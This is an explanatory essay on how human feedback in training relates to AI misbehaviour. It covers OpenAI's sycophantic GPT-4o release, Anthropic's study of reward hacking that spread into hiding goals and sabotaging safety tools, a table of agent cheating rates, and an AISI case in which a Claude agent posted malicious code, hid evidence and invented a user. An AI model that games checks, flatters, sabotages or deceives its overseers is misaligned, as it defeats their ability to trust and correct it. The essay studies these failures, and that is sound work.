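The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. The thumbs ratings had also supplied part of the reward in training. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, users in the trial would probably have approved of it too, so the trial was a poor check for this fault.

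Expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new model before launch, were a more independent check. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI then weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

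Users therefore supplied more feedback for training, but the people best placed to notice the fault had too little influence on the decision to release the model. Someone counting human labels would have seen more human involvement in this update than in one without the ratings, but could not have told from the count that the labels came from people who had reason to enjoy the fault.

### The withdrawal and what OpenAI changed

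The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

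OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements of updates include their known limitations.

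OpenAI also said it was changing how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would address the cause more directly than a new test, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and the company did not explain how it would measure it.

Restoring the old model repaired the damage without any new training. OpenAI could do this because it still had a good earlier version and found the fault quickly. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, going back also worked better than continuing from a damaged policy. A developer who discovers a fault only after months of further training would lose that training by going back, and may try to repair the model instead.

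### Learning to cheat on Claude's training tasks

Researchers at Anthropic tested that kind of repair in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025). They wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere. The experiment went as follows:

1. They took a pretrained model and taught it that certain ways of cheating exist, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt.
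2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from the training of Anthropic's Claude models. They selected tasks on which they knew that cheating was possible.
3. They tested it in other situations, including conversations about its goals and work on software for safety research.

The tasks had automatic checks, and no person reviewed each solution. The model learned to make the checks report success without solving the tasks, much as Helff and colleagues' models passed a weak checker without finding a rule.

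When the model learned to cheat during training, its misbehaviour also rose sharply on all the other tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide harmful goals behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts, and its tools were on average 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat.

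Nobody had trained the model to do any of this. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that the model had learned from its pretraining data to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating strengthened the other behaviour too. They tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. How much misbehaviour spread to other tasks therefore depended on how the model understood the cheating, not only on how often it cheated.

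The researchers made cheating easier for the model by describing the cheats and choosing vulnerable tasks, and they did not test a released version of Claude. The experiment shows that cheating in real training tasks can lead to serious misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary commercial training. The researchers also did not compare more human feedback with less, so they identified a faulty check as the cause rather than the absence of people.

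### How much later feedback repaired

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the model with RLHF, using prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. The misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research.

A developer could easily mistake this for a full repair. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of both conversations and agentic tasks, and RLHF reduces the rate in conversations to 1% but leaves the rate in agentic tasks unchanged. If conversations make up 90% of the developer's tests, the average rate falls from 30% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. This is almost an eightfold drop, but the model is as dangerous as before when it works as an agent. The fault is also harder to find, because a person who talks to the model will see nothing wrong.

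RLHF worked much better when the researchers used more varied prompts, including agentic ones. So human feedback can repair some of the damage if it covers the kinds of situation in which the model misbehaves. Reward models have the same problem of distribution shift, but here the developer may not know which situations to cover. The researchers compared the variety of prompts, so their results can't be used to estimate how many new human labels a repair would need.

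Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. This is probably safer than repairing the model later, because the developer has to find the flaws in a known set of training tasks rather than guess every setting in which the trained model might behave badly. Someone still has to examine the tasks and the model's solutions during training.

Anthropic continued this work with further research published in August 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the research found that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

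### Cheating rates in December 2026

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. The test measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal reports from the same test.

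| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

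These rates do not isolate the effect of less human feedback, because the models differ in their pretraining, training tasks, quality of automatic checks and amount of safety training. Gray Swan does not report how developers trained them. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of human feedback and run the same test on each.

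Other evidence does suggest that training matters more than ability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers thought developers' training and alignment techniques were the cause. When a user challenged them, fewer than half of the models said that breaking the rules was wrong. But training and alignment techniques include everything from the design of the checks to the choice of human raters, so the researchers' explanation does not single out human feedback either.

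### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano gave a much more pessimistic assessment at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their argument that training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for genuinely helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

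Christiano's example came from an AISI evaluation of a Claude agent. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid evidence of its actions and invented another user to persuade them that its request was reasonable. The evaluation tested an already trained model, so it cannot show which part of the training was responsible for this behavior.

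Christiano considers the risk of an AI takeover within three years to be high, and puts it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said that he was speaking as a private citizen. These figures are one expert's judgement and could not be derived from any experiment on human feedback.

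Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary of their interview in *Paul Christiano* (2026). But he doubts this will be enough for superintelligence, where he thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping people in control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had taken a more optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to require reliable performance in minor roles before trusting an AI system with important ones, so a system that pursued its instructions in a harmful way would fail early. They also want to rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as monitoring and limits on what it can access, because they doubt that training alone can make a model safe in every setting.

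GPT-4o gives this view some support, because although OpenAI's tests missed the fault, the company noticed it within days of release and could still restore the old version. Anthropic's repaired model is harder to reconcile with it. A good record in conversations would have been a reason to give that model more responsibility, but its worst behaviour appeared only in agentic work. Extending trust gradually protects people only if a model's early roles are similar enough to its later ones to reveal the fault, and if mistakes in the later roles can still be undone. Christiano's scenario differs most from a bad chatbot update on the second condition, since he defines a takeover as a situation in which people can no longer stop the AI systems.

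### What developers publish about human involvement

Outsiders have little information to settle this disagreement for any particular model. In its longer account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI is unusually open about a failure and lists the kinds of reward signal it uses, but it doesn't give the number of human labels or the weight of any signal. OpenAI says that people or existing models write the example responses used before reinforcement learning, but not in what proportion. The account also doesn't explain what the primary reward signal consists of, so readers cannot tell whether the user ratings displaced the judgement of trained raters, another AI, or some mixture.

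Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek have published more, including counts of the human or AI comparisons used in Constitutional AI, Llama 2 and R1. But these figures cover individual projects, and Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

Totals would also leave out much of what matters. A reader who knew that OpenAI had added millions of user ratings (an invented figure) would probably have expected a better model. Readers would learn more from knowing who made the judgements, how much each kind counted in the reward, and whether people had judged the latest version's agentic work as well as its conversations. For the April update, the most useful fact would have been that some expert testers had doubts and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI published that only after withdrawing the model.
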